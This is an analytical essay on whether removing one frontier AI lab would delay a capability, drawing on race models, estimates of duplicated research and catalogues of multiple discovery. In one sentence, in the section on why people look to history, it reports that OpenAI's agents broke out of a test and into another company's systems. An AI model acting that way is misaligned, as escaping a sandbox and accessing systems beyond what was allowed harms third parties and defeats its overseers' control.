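# Would Removing One AI Lab Delay a Capability? Evidence from Simultaneous Invention and Innovation Races

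## What it means for an AI lab to be replaceable

A *frontier lab* is a company whose best AI model is at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. There are only a few, and the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Leaders at several of these companies say publicly that the technology could end in disaster, so people often ask why they keep building it. A common answer is that stopping would achieve little, since somebody else would build the same systems anyway.

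That answer is a claim about *replaceability*, the extent to which a lab's result would still arrive at about the same time if the lab dropped out. Replaceability comes in degrees. "Others would build it" is true whether a rival is three weeks or three years behind.

### Who makes the claim and who disputes it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the idea most plainly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He argues that the recipe is so simple that powerful systems almost emerge by themselves once someone combines enough data and computing power. He doesn't specify how many months of delay "nearly as fast" would allow.

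Anthropic has since adopted similar reasoning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for deciding when a model is safe enough to train and release. Under earlier versions, the company promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Anthropic still firmly promises to delay on its own if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so in effect it treats its lead as the length of time it can safely delay. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it.

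OpenAI's position is less clear. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which suggests he thinks a single lab's restraint has some value. But he also regards new algorithms largely as discoveries that labs tend to make as they scale up their computing power. If so, a rival with enough chips would probably find most of the same algorithms, and any one lab is more replaceable than its record of inventions suggests.

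In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced on his blog in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing together. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. On 12 September the four biggest labs went further and backed slower development, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that the industry's proposals depend on rivals acting together and to some extent on regulation. That same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the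 United States cannot pause because China will not, according to Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Two different arguments are mixed together here. Amodei's sentence is about when the system arrives, which he says would be almost as soon without his lab. The argument from competitive pressure is about what happens to a lab that stops. Axios called this problem a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop. This may explain why no lab stops, but it isn't evidence that stopping would be useless, because a lab could ruin itself by dropping out and still delay some capability by a year.

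Outside the labs, the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead also concluded that a pause by one lab would accomplish little, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The article relies heavily on Anthropic's own statements for this conclusion, so it adds little independent evidence.

Most objectors attack some other part of the argument. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered the July letter with "It is their company. They could just stop" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). His point is about responsibility and would hold even if a rival were a week behind. Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the others would carry on. Four of the people supposedly trapped in the race (Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei) are rich, capable and able to talk to one another, and Grace asks what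 prevents them from agreeing to a mutual pause.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a conditional pause. One lab stops its capability research and moves the staff to safety work and products, then resumes training if the pause does not lead others to pause. The pause is meant to change rivals' decisions while risking only a limited amount of the lab's time. Irving concedes that the company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

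Grace and Irving could both be right, and Amodei could still be right about what happens if rivals ignore the pause. Others challenge Amodei more directly. They argue that a few individuals chose to make the early bets behind today's AI, and that without them, nobody might have made those bets for years.

### Who gets there and when

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation they want. That sentence does not cover how much later the capability would arrive, which has to be worked out separately.

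We can know who would replace a supplier without knowing how long the replacement would take. Suppose a household has run out of milk, and two flatmates, Ana and Ben, each plan to buy some on the way home. Ana is due at six and Ben at ten past. If Ana's train breaks down, Ben supplies the milk and the household waits ten minutes longer. If Ben had instead planned to buy milk at the weekend, he would still replace Ana, but the household would wait several days.

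Removing a lab can also delay a capability without changing which lab reaches it first. Suppose Ben had phoned Ana to warn her that the corner shop was shut, which saved her a detour. Without Ben, Ana still gets home first, but later. Similarly, a lab that would not win a race may still speed up the lab that does.

Removing one lab from the race can delay a capability, or it can change which lab gets there first while leaving the date almost unchanged. Whether a delay of a week or six months is small depends on what people do with the time. A commenter called Nick, reacting on thezvi to the July letter, used to think slowing down was pointless. Nick believes a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but that AI agents have since sped up the best safety researchers so much that an extra six months might now decide the outcome.

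Removing a lab might also send development down a different path. If Ana never comes home, Ben might buy oat milk, and the household might get used to it. The essay *the counterfactual quiet agi timeline* is a thought experiment about an AI history in which the founders of the early labs never took up the idea of human-level AI, nobody worried about it outside science fiction, and the public first learned about language models in a "productivity spring" in 2025. The essay grants that DeepMind, OpenAI and their initial focus on safety accelerated progress, but argues that they also shaped what the industry thought it was building and whether it treated safety as part of the job. Estimates of delay will miss changes like these, because they can't be measured in months.

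Which lab develops a capability first may matter more than when. Anthropic warns that a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe, and this concern is reasonable if the lab that stops is the careful one. But the labs can't all be more careful than their competitors, and as Felstead observes, each may believe that it is and conclude that it should keep going.

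### Measuring the time lost

Amodei's sentence is about the *counterfactual delay*, the extra time until anyone reaches a capability, compared with the world in which the missing lab kept working. In the household it was ten minutes in one version and several days in another. The delay ends when anyone succeeds, so a lab's own setback does not count towards it. A lab is highly replaceable if this delay is short. The delay could be negative if a lab closed and its engineers and chips went to a rival that made better use of them. This is one reason it matters how a lab drops out. Under Irving's plan the staff stay where they are, whereas a bankruptcy would scatter them.

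A natural first guess at the delay is the *runner-up gap*, the time between the first team's success and when the second team succeeds or would have succeeded. The definition includes "would have" because runners-up often give up once another team succeeds. For example, if Ana buys milk and texts Ben that it is in the fridge, he walks past the shop, and nobody sees that he would have bought milk ten minutes after her.

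Historians of science face the same problem. They call a discovery a *multiple* when two or more people or teams made it independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. A *singleton* is a discovery with only one known discoverer. Some singletons are *forestalled multiples*, meaning that others would have made the same discovery if the first announcement had not stopped them. Counting only recorded multiples therefore makes discoverers look less replaceable than they were.

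The runner-up gap can also understate the delay. A *spillover* is knowledge or output from one team that speeds up another, such as a published method, a researcher who changes employer, or a product that shows rivals what is possible. If a lab drops out, the runner-up no longer benefits from that lab's future spillovers and may arrive later than the gap suggested.

The size of this correction will vary from lab to lab. The essay *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* puts Anthropic's leakage of research at "plausibly low-ish". Its example is reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. As far as the writer knows, little about them leaked from Anthropic until OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had largely exposed the approach. The writer worries more about rivalry. There are few real frontier labs, so Anthropic's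 presence probably pushes OpenAI to release products sooner and with less care. Both judgements are one observer's impressions, not measurements, but they show why a lab's effect on the date need not depend on whether it comes first.

Gaps and delays describe how a race turned out. For a race that is still running, economists use the *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that a team succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. A team with a constant hazard rate of 10% a month has a one-in-ten chance of success this month and, if it fails, the same chance next month. For a team that is steadily working through a known list of problems, the rate should rise as the list gets shorter. The delay from removing one AI lab depends heavily on whether the hazard rate in AI development is constant or rising.

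### Leaving now or never having existed

"What if this lab were gone?" can mean at least two things, and people in this debate confuse them. A lab that closes today leaves behind its published methods, the former employees it trained and the competitors it provoked, while a lab that never existed leaves none of these. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so if OpenAI had never existed, Anthropic probably wouldn't exist either, at least not in a recognisable form.

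*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that Anthropic's current work brings advanced AI closer "at least a little", but not by much, since other companies are already racing each other. It also argues that the founding of the company, and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI, probably did bring advanced AI significantly closer. Both claims can be true, because a field with several well-funded teams at a similar stage can lose one and barely slow down, while the same field some years earlier, with only one or two teams pursuing an unfashionable idea, might have stalled.

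Someone deciding whether a lab should pause next month needs to know what would happen if it left now. The effect of never having founded the lab matters for judging what its founders did, or for deciding whether to start a new one. Evidence about one question applies to the other only after considerable adjustment, so the claim that a capability would have happened anyway in 2019 is not by itself evidence that the same is true in 2026.

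### Why anyone looks to history

Nobody can observe the same year both with and without OpenAI. Even if a lab paused, observers would see what its rivals did afterwards but would still have to guess what they would have done without the pause. Pauses are also rare. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called on all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no lab paused, as Felstead recounts. OpenAI did halt some of its own model development in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems, but a partial halt at one company provides little basis for an estimate.

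The alternative is to start from a *base rate*, which is how often something happened in a set of past cases, and use it as a first estimate for a new case. The result can depend on which set, or *reference class*, the analyst chooses. A new AI capability resembles a scientific discovery in that several groups often work towards it from the same published ideas. It also resembles a very large engineering project in that only a few organisations can pay for it. Discoveries in general may have had many potential finders, and billion-dollar projects may have had only a few potential builders. If so, an analyst who uses discoveries as the reference class will find labs more replaceable than one who uses large projects, though neither choice is obviously wrong.

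Three bodies of evidence offer a starting point. Historians and sociologists have catalogued discoveries that people made more than once, and the sociologist Robert Merton argued that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science. Economists have modeled research races to predict how the remaining competitors behave when one leaves, and have recently built some formal models of restraint by a single AI lab. Other researchers have measured how much a field lost when a particular scientist, inventor or team died, quit or closed down. These studies come closest to testing what would happen if an AI lab were removed, an experiment nobody can run.

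## How to calculate the delay when one competitor is removed

Suppose several labs are working towards the same capability and each will reach it on some date. The capability arrives on the earliest of those dates. Removing a lab therefore delays the capability only if that lab would have been first. The delay is then the runner-up gap, which is the time between the first and second dates.

Nobody knows beforehand who will come first, so an estimate has to average over the ways the race could go:

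*expected delay = chance that the missing lab would have come first × average runner-up gap when it does*

In the household example, suppose Ana brings the milk home before Ben on three evenings out of five, and on those evenings she arrives ten minutes ahead of him on average. Without Ana, the household would wait an average of six minutes longer per evening.

The formula uses the gap in races that this lab wins, which may differ from the usual gap. Removing a lab that wins only one race in ten, but by five years, causes an expected delay of six months, the same as removing a lab that wins every race by six months.

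The formula is an accounting identity that holds for any race in which removing the lab leaves its rivals' dates unchanged. Those dates may change, because rivals may speed up or slow down after the lab leaves, and they lose its spillovers.

### One race, three models

If four equal labs are competing and the expected wait until one of them succeeds is 24 months, the delay from removing one lab depends on how research turns effort into results.

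In a *memoryless race*, past work does not change a team's present chance of success. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models competition between firms this way. Each firm's spending determines a constant hazard rate, which is its chance of success per unit of time if it has not yet succeeded, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. Hazard rates add, so if four equal labs together have a 1-in-24 chance each month, each has a 1-in-96 chance, and three together have a 1-in-32 chance. Removing one lab therefore raises the average wait from 24 months to 32, a delay of 8 months.

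The formula gives the same answer. Each of the four labs has a one-in-four chance of coming first. If the removed lab would have come first, the other three would need another 32 months on average, because they are no closer to success than when they started. The average delay is a quarter of that, or 8 months. If the labs are unequal, removing one with a share *s* of the total hazard rate delays the capability by *s*/(1 − *s*) times the original wait. Removing a lab with half the total would add 24 months, and removing one with a tenth would add less than 3.

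In a *steady-progress race*, teams accumulate progress, and the leader finishes ahead of the next team by roughly its current lead. Suppose the four labs will finish after 24, 27, 30 and 35 months. Removing the leader delays the capability by 3 months, while removing any other lab causes no delay.

If the dates are uncertain, removing either lab may cause some delay on average. Suppose the second lab will finish in month 27, and the leader is equally likely to finish in month 24 or month 30. Half the time the leader wins by 3 months, so removing it causes an average delay of 1.5 months. The other half of the time the second lab wins by 3 months, so removing that lab also causes an average delay of 1.5 months.

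Both of these models treat the labs as working separately. In a *pooled-research model*, the labs build on each other's results, and the field's speed is proportional to its total effort raised to a power, λ (lambda). If λ is 1, removing a quarter of the effort reduces the speed by a quarter, so the same work takes 24 × 4/3 = 32 months, again a delay of 8 months. If λ is 0.5, the time is multiplied by only the square root of 4/3, which gives about 27.7 months, a delay of about 3.7 months.

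The formula for the expected delay does not apply when labs pool their research, because removing one lab changes when its rivals would reach the capability. In that case, removing a lab that never comes first delays the capability as much as removing an equally large lab that always does.

Removing several labs can also cause a longer delay than the sum of the delays from removing each one alone. In the memoryless race, removing one lab delays the capability by 8 months, but removing two halves the total hazard rate and delays it by 24. In the steady-progress race, removing the second lab causes no delay and removing the leader causes a 3-month delay, but removing both causes a 6-month delay. So even if every lab is right that its own exit would cause little delay, several exits together could cause a long one. This matters for Irving's conditional pause, which is meant to spread to other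 labs.

### How much research is duplicated

The exponent λ measures how much of the field's work is duplication. When λ is below 1, some researchers repeat others' work, so losing them slows progress less than their numbers suggest. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) gives an example of accidental duplication, in which two researchers unknowingly make the same improvement to inkjet printing. Firms may also knowingly run parallel programs because each wants the patent.

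A lab may not notice the effect in its own work. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997), each researcher sees results rise in proportion to effort, but results across the whole economy rise less than proportionally. So if a lab doubles its staff and its output doubles, this doesn't show that the field would lose that much output without the lab.

Estimates of λ vary widely. Jones and Williams calculated a plausible lower bound of about 0.5 for the US economy by multiplying a 30% return on research spending by that spending's 2.2% share of output, then dividing by productivity growth of 1.25% a year. They also mention Samuel Kortum's much lower estimate of about 0.2, but doubt it because it relies on patent counts, which show an odd pattern over the twentieth century. The low figure became harder to dismiss when Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in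 the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a higher value of 0.75, an assumption it takes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that the US productivity data can't be used to estimate λ precisely. The number of researchers and productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. The best fit for λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so zero can't be ruled out.

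They got a better estimate from Stockfish, a free chess program, because the amount of testing by its contributors was less closely correlated with its progress. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. Chess software is more like AI research than the US economy is, but contributors may have run more tests when progress looked promising, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

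| Value of λ | Where it comes from | Delay from losing one of four equal labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No duplicated work | 8.0 months |
| 0.75 | Assumed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 5.8 months |
| 0.5 | Lower bound from Jones and Williams | 3.7 months |
| 0.39 | Chess software, Erdil and colleagues | 2.9 months |
| 0.2 | Average found by Sequeira and Neves | 1.4 months |

None of these estimates comes from removing a whole organization. Colleagues in one lab can divide up the work, whereas rival labs that keep secrets will often repeat each other's experiments. Closing one lab may therefore remove more duplication than taking a quarter of the staff from every lab, which is a reason to prefer the lower half of the table. A lab with an unusual approach is an exception, because other labs duplicate less of its work.

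Economists already apply this kind of equation to AI. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, contains one version for software and another for chips. But the latest estimates mostly measure something other than λ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the "return to research" in AI at about 1, because algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly triples. That figure combines λ with how quickly ideas get harder to find, so a return near 1 does not show that there is little duplication. In the chess data, the combined figure was 0.83 although λ was only 0.39.

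Growth in effort has a larger effect on the delay. The 24-month example assumes constant effort, but Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier labs grow two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold. If the field's total effort triples every year, and the remaining labs keep growing at that pace, three labs reach any given level of effort 3.1 months later than four would have. The delay therefore can't exceed 3.1 months, however long the project is. Losing one of four labs delays a 24-month project by 2.8 months if λ is 1 and 2.1 months if λ is 0.5.

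This limit would not hold if the missing lab were the reason for the growth, for example because investors had funded the other labs after seeing its products. It would also loosen if growth slowed.

### Telling the models apart

The memoryless race and the pooled model with λ at 1 both give a wait of 32 months for three labs, so arrival dates alone can't distinguish them, but the gap between the winner and the runner-up can. In a memoryless race between *n* equal rivals, the average gap is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the average wait for the winner, so it is always longer than that wait. If the average wait is 24 months, the average gap is 48 months for two rivals, 32 for four, and a little over 25 for twenty.

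If four labs spend about two years on a problem in a memoryless race, the second would finish within three months of the first only about 9% of the time. Three such finishes in a row, on unrelated problems, would happen less than once in a thousand tries.

The estimated delay also depends on when the clock starts. Suppose that nobody can succeed until a new generation of chips arrives in month 21, and that the four labs then run a memoryless race with an average wait of 3 months. The expected total is still 24 months, but the average gap between the first and second labs is only 4 months, and losing one lab adds 1 month instead of 8. An observer who started the clock at month zero would wrongly conclude that the labs had been making steady progress.

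Partial results are another way to test whether a race is steady-progress or memoryless. In a steady-progress race, a lab's prototypes and test scores should predict when it will finish, and the leader at the halfway point should usually win. In a memoryless race, they should have no predictive value. Most real research probably falls between the two. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, made a firm's hazard rate depend on its current effort and on the knowledge it has built up, some of which it may lose as staff leave. If the accumulated knowledge has no effect, his model becomes a memoryless race.

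A short gap is harder to interpret when labs learn from each other. In a close steady-progress race, a short gap means that removing the winner would cause little delay. But if labs share everything they learn, they all arrive at about the same time, so the gap is close to zero even though removing any one of them might delay the capability by months. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to check whether, before the finish, rivals speed up after a lab publishes a method and slow down when it stops publishing. Competitors who finish together are much better evidence of replaceability if they learned nothing from each other than if they finished together because they read the same papers.

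### Why finishing dates cluster

The new chips in the example are a shared input, something that every lab must wait for. Shared inputs bring the labs' finishing dates closer together. A published method, a public dataset or a fall in the price of computing power can have the same effect.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes one such constraint. Larger computing projects take longer to build, and these lead times add up, so Epoch expects AI progress to slow as projects grow. If all labs are waiting for the same kind of data center, removing one lab may hardly change when the capability arrives.

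Labs also finish together when they choose the same approach, but they can finish far apart when they choose different ones. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) points out that basic research sometimes has only one right method, and nobody knows in advance which it is. One team's success can then coincide with another's failure. For example, four labs might each try a different one of four possible methods, where each method takes 24 months to try and only one works. If the lab with the right method is removed, the other three finish their failed attempts in month 24 and need another 24 months to try the remaining method. Any given lab has a one-in-four chance of having the right method, so the expected delay from removing it is a quarter of 24 months, or 6 months. If all four labs had tried the same method at the same speed, removing one would have caused no delay.

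The number of labs is therefore a poor measure of how replaceable each lab is. Four labs with the same plan can easily replace each other if the plan is right, but if it is wrong, losing one of them matters less than losing a fifth lab with a different plan.

### Runners-up who stop

All these calculations require knowing how much later the runner-up would have succeeded, which nobody can observe if the runner-up stops once beaten. According to *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, recorded cases of simultaneous invention do not necessarily understate duplicated research by much.

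The average of the recorded gaps can still be badly wrong. Suppose the original four-lab memoryless race were run a hundred times, and the losers always gave up six months after the winner's announcement. About 17 of the races would have a second finisher, on average 2.9 months after the first. A historian who averaged those 17 gaps would estimate the runner-up gap at about 3 months, when the true average is 32. A historian who concluded that nobody else could have solved the other 83 problems would overestimate the gap.

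We can correct this if the hazard rate is constant and we have records of how long the losers kept trying. The corrected delay is the total months of trying, including failed attempts, divided by the number of second finishes. The 17 successful runners-up contribute about 50 months and the 83 failed attempts about 500. Dividing the total by 17 gives roughly 32 months, the correct answer.

The correction needs some teams to keep trying after the first one wins, so it doesn't work if everyone stops at that point. It also doesn't work when progress is steady, because a team that stopped at month 24 might have been three months or three years from finishing. In both cases, the best evidence is dated notebooks, drafts or prototypes that show how far the losers had got.

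Some runners-up stop long before anyone wins. Doraszelski notes that in models where progress is entirely predictable, a firm that falls even slightly behind drops out at once because it can see that it will lose. Suppose the lab due to finish at month 27 gives up after one month, and the others do the same. If the leader then closes at month 20, the best remaining lab resumes with 26 months of work left and finishes at month 46. The delay is 22 months, compared with 3 if that lab had kept working.

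## Catalogues of simultaneous discovery and what they can show

Two or more people sometimes make the same discovery independently, and scholars have been collecting examples for more than a century. The best-known early list, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, has 148 such discoveries and inventions. Ogburn and Thomas attributed inventions to mental ability and the state of the culture, meaning existing knowledge and tools. They argued that natural ability changes little between generations, so a large population always has enough able people. The culture does change, and in their view, once it contains both boats and steam engines, somebody will put an engine in a boat.

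Later lists were longer. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, drew on 264 multiples. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton eventually gathered 1,434, which took a decade of searching by hand, according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*

Multiple discoveries can be years apart. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also counts cases where a scientist unknowingly repeats an earlier discovery. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, gives the example of semiregular tilings, which cover a flat surface with more than one kind of regular polygon. Johannes Kepler classified them in 1619, Paul Robin in 1887, Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and Alfredo Andreini in 1907. The classification might have arrived 268 years later without Kepler, but only two years later without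 Sommerville, if nobody had noticed the earlier versions. A list counts both rediscoveries alike, so we can infer little about delay from the number of multiples on it.

### Merton's stronger thesis

Merton thought multiples were so common that they should count as the normal case, with singletons as the exceptions that need explaining. He even proposed that all discoveries are multiples in principle, including those that look like singletons. On this view, many singletons are forestalled multiples, cut short by the first announcement.

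Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, left many of his findings unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's argument that other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of Cavendish's work, so the discoveries can't have depended on one exceptional mind.

Cavendish's secrecy also makes his case useful for measuring delay, because nobody abandoned a problem on learning that he had solved it. He established the inverse-square law of electric force in the early 1770s, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it a little over a decade later, in 1785. Cavendish found the relation we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it 46 years later, in 1827. These gaps may be shorter than is typical, since historians most easily recognize a discovery in an old notebook when later scientists have made the same discovery.

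Merton also pointed out that scientists worry about being beaten to a discovery, which makes sense if other people are close behind. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments, and gives the example of Charles Darwin, whom Alfred Russel Wallace almost beat to the theory of natural selection. But the worry is only evidence of what scientists believe about their rivals, whom they may overestimate.

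The thesis leaves room for scientific geniuses, whom Merton defines as people who make many discoveries that a group of less talented scientists would otherwise have made between them. Suppose a genius makes ten discoveries, each of which someone else would have made two years later. Replacing the genius might still take ten people, and if each discovery depended on the one before, the delays could add up to twenty years.

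### Could anything refute it?

In a passage that Whitty quotes, Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", meaning that no evidence seemed able to correct it. A second discoverer confirms the hypothesis, but the lack of one doesn't count against it, because the discovery may have been a forestalled multiple. The hypothesis also sets no deadline, since it holds only "in principle", so a rediscovery after 268 years counts in its favor.

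The claim could be proved wrong if it set a deadline, such as that others would make most discoveries within five years. Findings that stayed secret, like Cavendish's, would then be a fair test, provided that someone listed them before knowing which ones other people later repeated. The gaps before Ohm and Coulomb repeated Cavendish's findings would both count against this version of the claim.

In 1963, Merton was more careful about claiming that discoveries are inevitable than many people who cite him. He wrote that they are inevitable only under conditions that scholars had barely identified. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many researchers it takes to make success likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of researchers working on a problem to one or a few, the discovery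 might not be inevitable, at least for a while.

Suppose each team has an even chance of solving a problem within five years, independently of the others. With ten teams, the chance that all fail is about one in a thousand, and losing one team raises it to about two in a thousand. With two teams, the chance that both fail is one in four, and losing one raises it to one in two. Merton's argument therefore gives little support to the assumption that nothing will be lost by removing one of a handful of competitors.

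### The chance model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained multiples with a picture of an orchard in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). A thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. Some apples end up with several hands on them, some with one and some with none. Simonton developed the same idea. If many people each have a small, independent chance of finding an idea, the number of discoverers per idea follows a *Poisson distribution*:

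*chance that exactly k people find an idea = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!*

Here μ (mu) is the average number of discoverers per idea, counting the ideas that nobody finds.

If μ is 1, nobody picks 368 of the thousand apples, one person picks each of another 368, and two or more people pick each of the remaining 264. So 37% of ideas go unfound, and 58% of those found (368 out of 632) are singletons.

In this model, discoverers are easier to replace than that suggests. Of the thousand pickers, 368 are alone and 632 share their apple with someone, so if we remove one discoverer at random, somebody else still finds the idea 63% of the time.

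This figure includes people who were second or third and whose absence would have made no difference. If we instead remove whoever found each idea first, someone else finds it only 42% of the time (264 of 632 ideas). An analyst who studies a lab *because* it was first should use the 42% figure.

| Average discoverers per idea (μ) | Ideas nobody finds | Singletons among ideas found | Still found without one random discoverer | Still found without the first discoverer |
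|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 77% | 39% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 58% | 63% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% | 86% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% | 95% | 84% |

The model gives the chance that somebody else finds the idea, but not how long that would take, which might be a week or a generation.

Estimating μ is also a problem because a catalogue of multiples leaves out ideas with one discoverer or none, so the estimate has to come from ideas with two or more. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets (three discoverers) to doublets (two) is μ/3, so one triplet for every three doublets suggests that μ is 1. The analyst then has to assume that the same distribution describes the ideas missing from the catalogue.

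Suppose there are another 10,000 apples on higher branches, with an average of 0.05 pickers each. They add about 476 singletons but only 12 doublets and almost no triplets, so the catalogue hardly changes, with 196 doublets instead of 184 and still about 61 triplets. But a person who picks a high apple has only a 5% chance of sharing it, while someone who knew only the catalogue would put that chance at about 63%.

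### Chance or the state of the culture?

In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a model in which each discovery makes another discovery of the same thing less likely, unlike in Price's orchard, where one person's success has no effect on anyone else's chances. This would happen if news of a discovery spread and people moved on to other problems. Brannigan and Wanner reported that their model fitted the historical counts better than the plain Poisson curve, and took this as support for the older view that multiples arise when the culture is ready for them.

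Simonton continued to defend chance, arguing in a 2004 book that it explains scientific creativity better than logic, genius or the spirit of the times. The counts in the catalogues may not be able to settle the matter. A series of computer simulations all began with the same chance process, but some versions let scientists hear of one another's successes and failures, and some made certain ideas easier to find than others. All produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and larger multiples. They differed in how many ideas nobody found, and no catalogue records that number.

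The plain Poisson curve seems to underestimate the number of large multiples. With μ at 1, a collection of 264 should contain, on average, fewer than one idea with six or more discoverers. Li and colleagues found that both Merton's and Simonton's collections have a long tail, with more of these heavily repeated discoveries than the curve predicts. Brannigan and Wanner's mechanism can't explain this by itself, because news that discourages repetition should make large multiples rarer. A simpler explanation is that some problems attract far more researchers than others. If so, replaceability varies a lot between problems, and the average could mislead us about any particular one.

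Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. The long tail supports only the weaker claim that people find some ideas many times over. Li and colleagues also say that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, so even if they are right, removing a well-funded organization could cause a delay.

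### Who gets onto the lists

To turn Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 multiples into a base rate, we would need to know how many comparable discoveries there were in total. Multiples would make up 74% of 200 discoveries but less than 1% of 20,000. We can't tell from the list which total is closer, because it contains only multiples.

The lists also favor famous discoveries. Historians search the letters and notebooks behind calculus or the telephone, but rarely do the same for a minor improvement to a valve. Important problems probably attract more researchers too, so some of the difference in how often simultaneous discoveries are recorded may be real. Clancy concludes in *How common is independent discovery?* that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas already known to be big and less common for the rest.

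Catalogues undercount multiples when runners-up give up, and they can also do so when biographers play down how closely their subjects watched the competition. Ernest Jones wrote that Sigmund Freud was never interested in questions of priority, but Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which he was. We don't know which of these biases is larger, so we can't treat a catalogue as a lower or upper limit on the true rate.

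### When are two discoveries the same?

Each entry in a catalogue also depends on a judgement that two people found the same thing. The historian Thomas Kuhn questioned that judgement for the conservation of energy, a standard example of simultaneous discovery. In a passage that Whitty quotes, Kuhn argues that the supposed co-discoverers had quickly and untidily produced the various pieces from which the theory was soon put together. People who supply different pieces aren't substitutes for one another, so removing one of them could delay the whole theory, even though a catalogue would list the others as co-discoverers.

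Theorems are easier to compare because they have exact statements, but Whitty still finds awkward cases. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin share credit for a founding result in the theory of hard computing problems, though Levin's version was only roughly equivalent to Cook's. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem about the maximum flow through a network in 1954, and Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in 1956. Whether Kotzig could have replaced them depends on whether the theorem's users needed the general version.

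*Re-inventing Willis* counts a rediscovery only when someone finds the same thing in the same way. Even under this strict rule, almost everything it examines was found at least twice. Its longest series of rediscoveries concerns branching processes, the mathematics of how family lines or chain reactions grow and die out. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot described them in the 1840s, and other researchers had rediscovered them six times by 1944.

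Requiring two discoveries to share a method is too strict for estimating delay, because a rival's product that does the same job ends the delay even if it works in a completely different way. But requiring only a shared topic is too loose, because people can work on a problem for years without producing a usable answer.

Automated searches have the same problem. Li and colleagues look for influential papers that each displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. This method pairs Alan Turing with Alonzo Church because both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. In support, the study reports that a highly disruptive paper and its most-cited source share a field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance, but two papers can easily share a field without making the same discovery.

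Two results can also match without being independent. Li and colleagues pair Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on the structure of DNA with that of James Watson and Francis Crick, who had seen some of Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes another automated search, in which 64 of the 80 papers checked were simultaneous discoveries. But 30 of those came from authors who had spread one finding over several publications.

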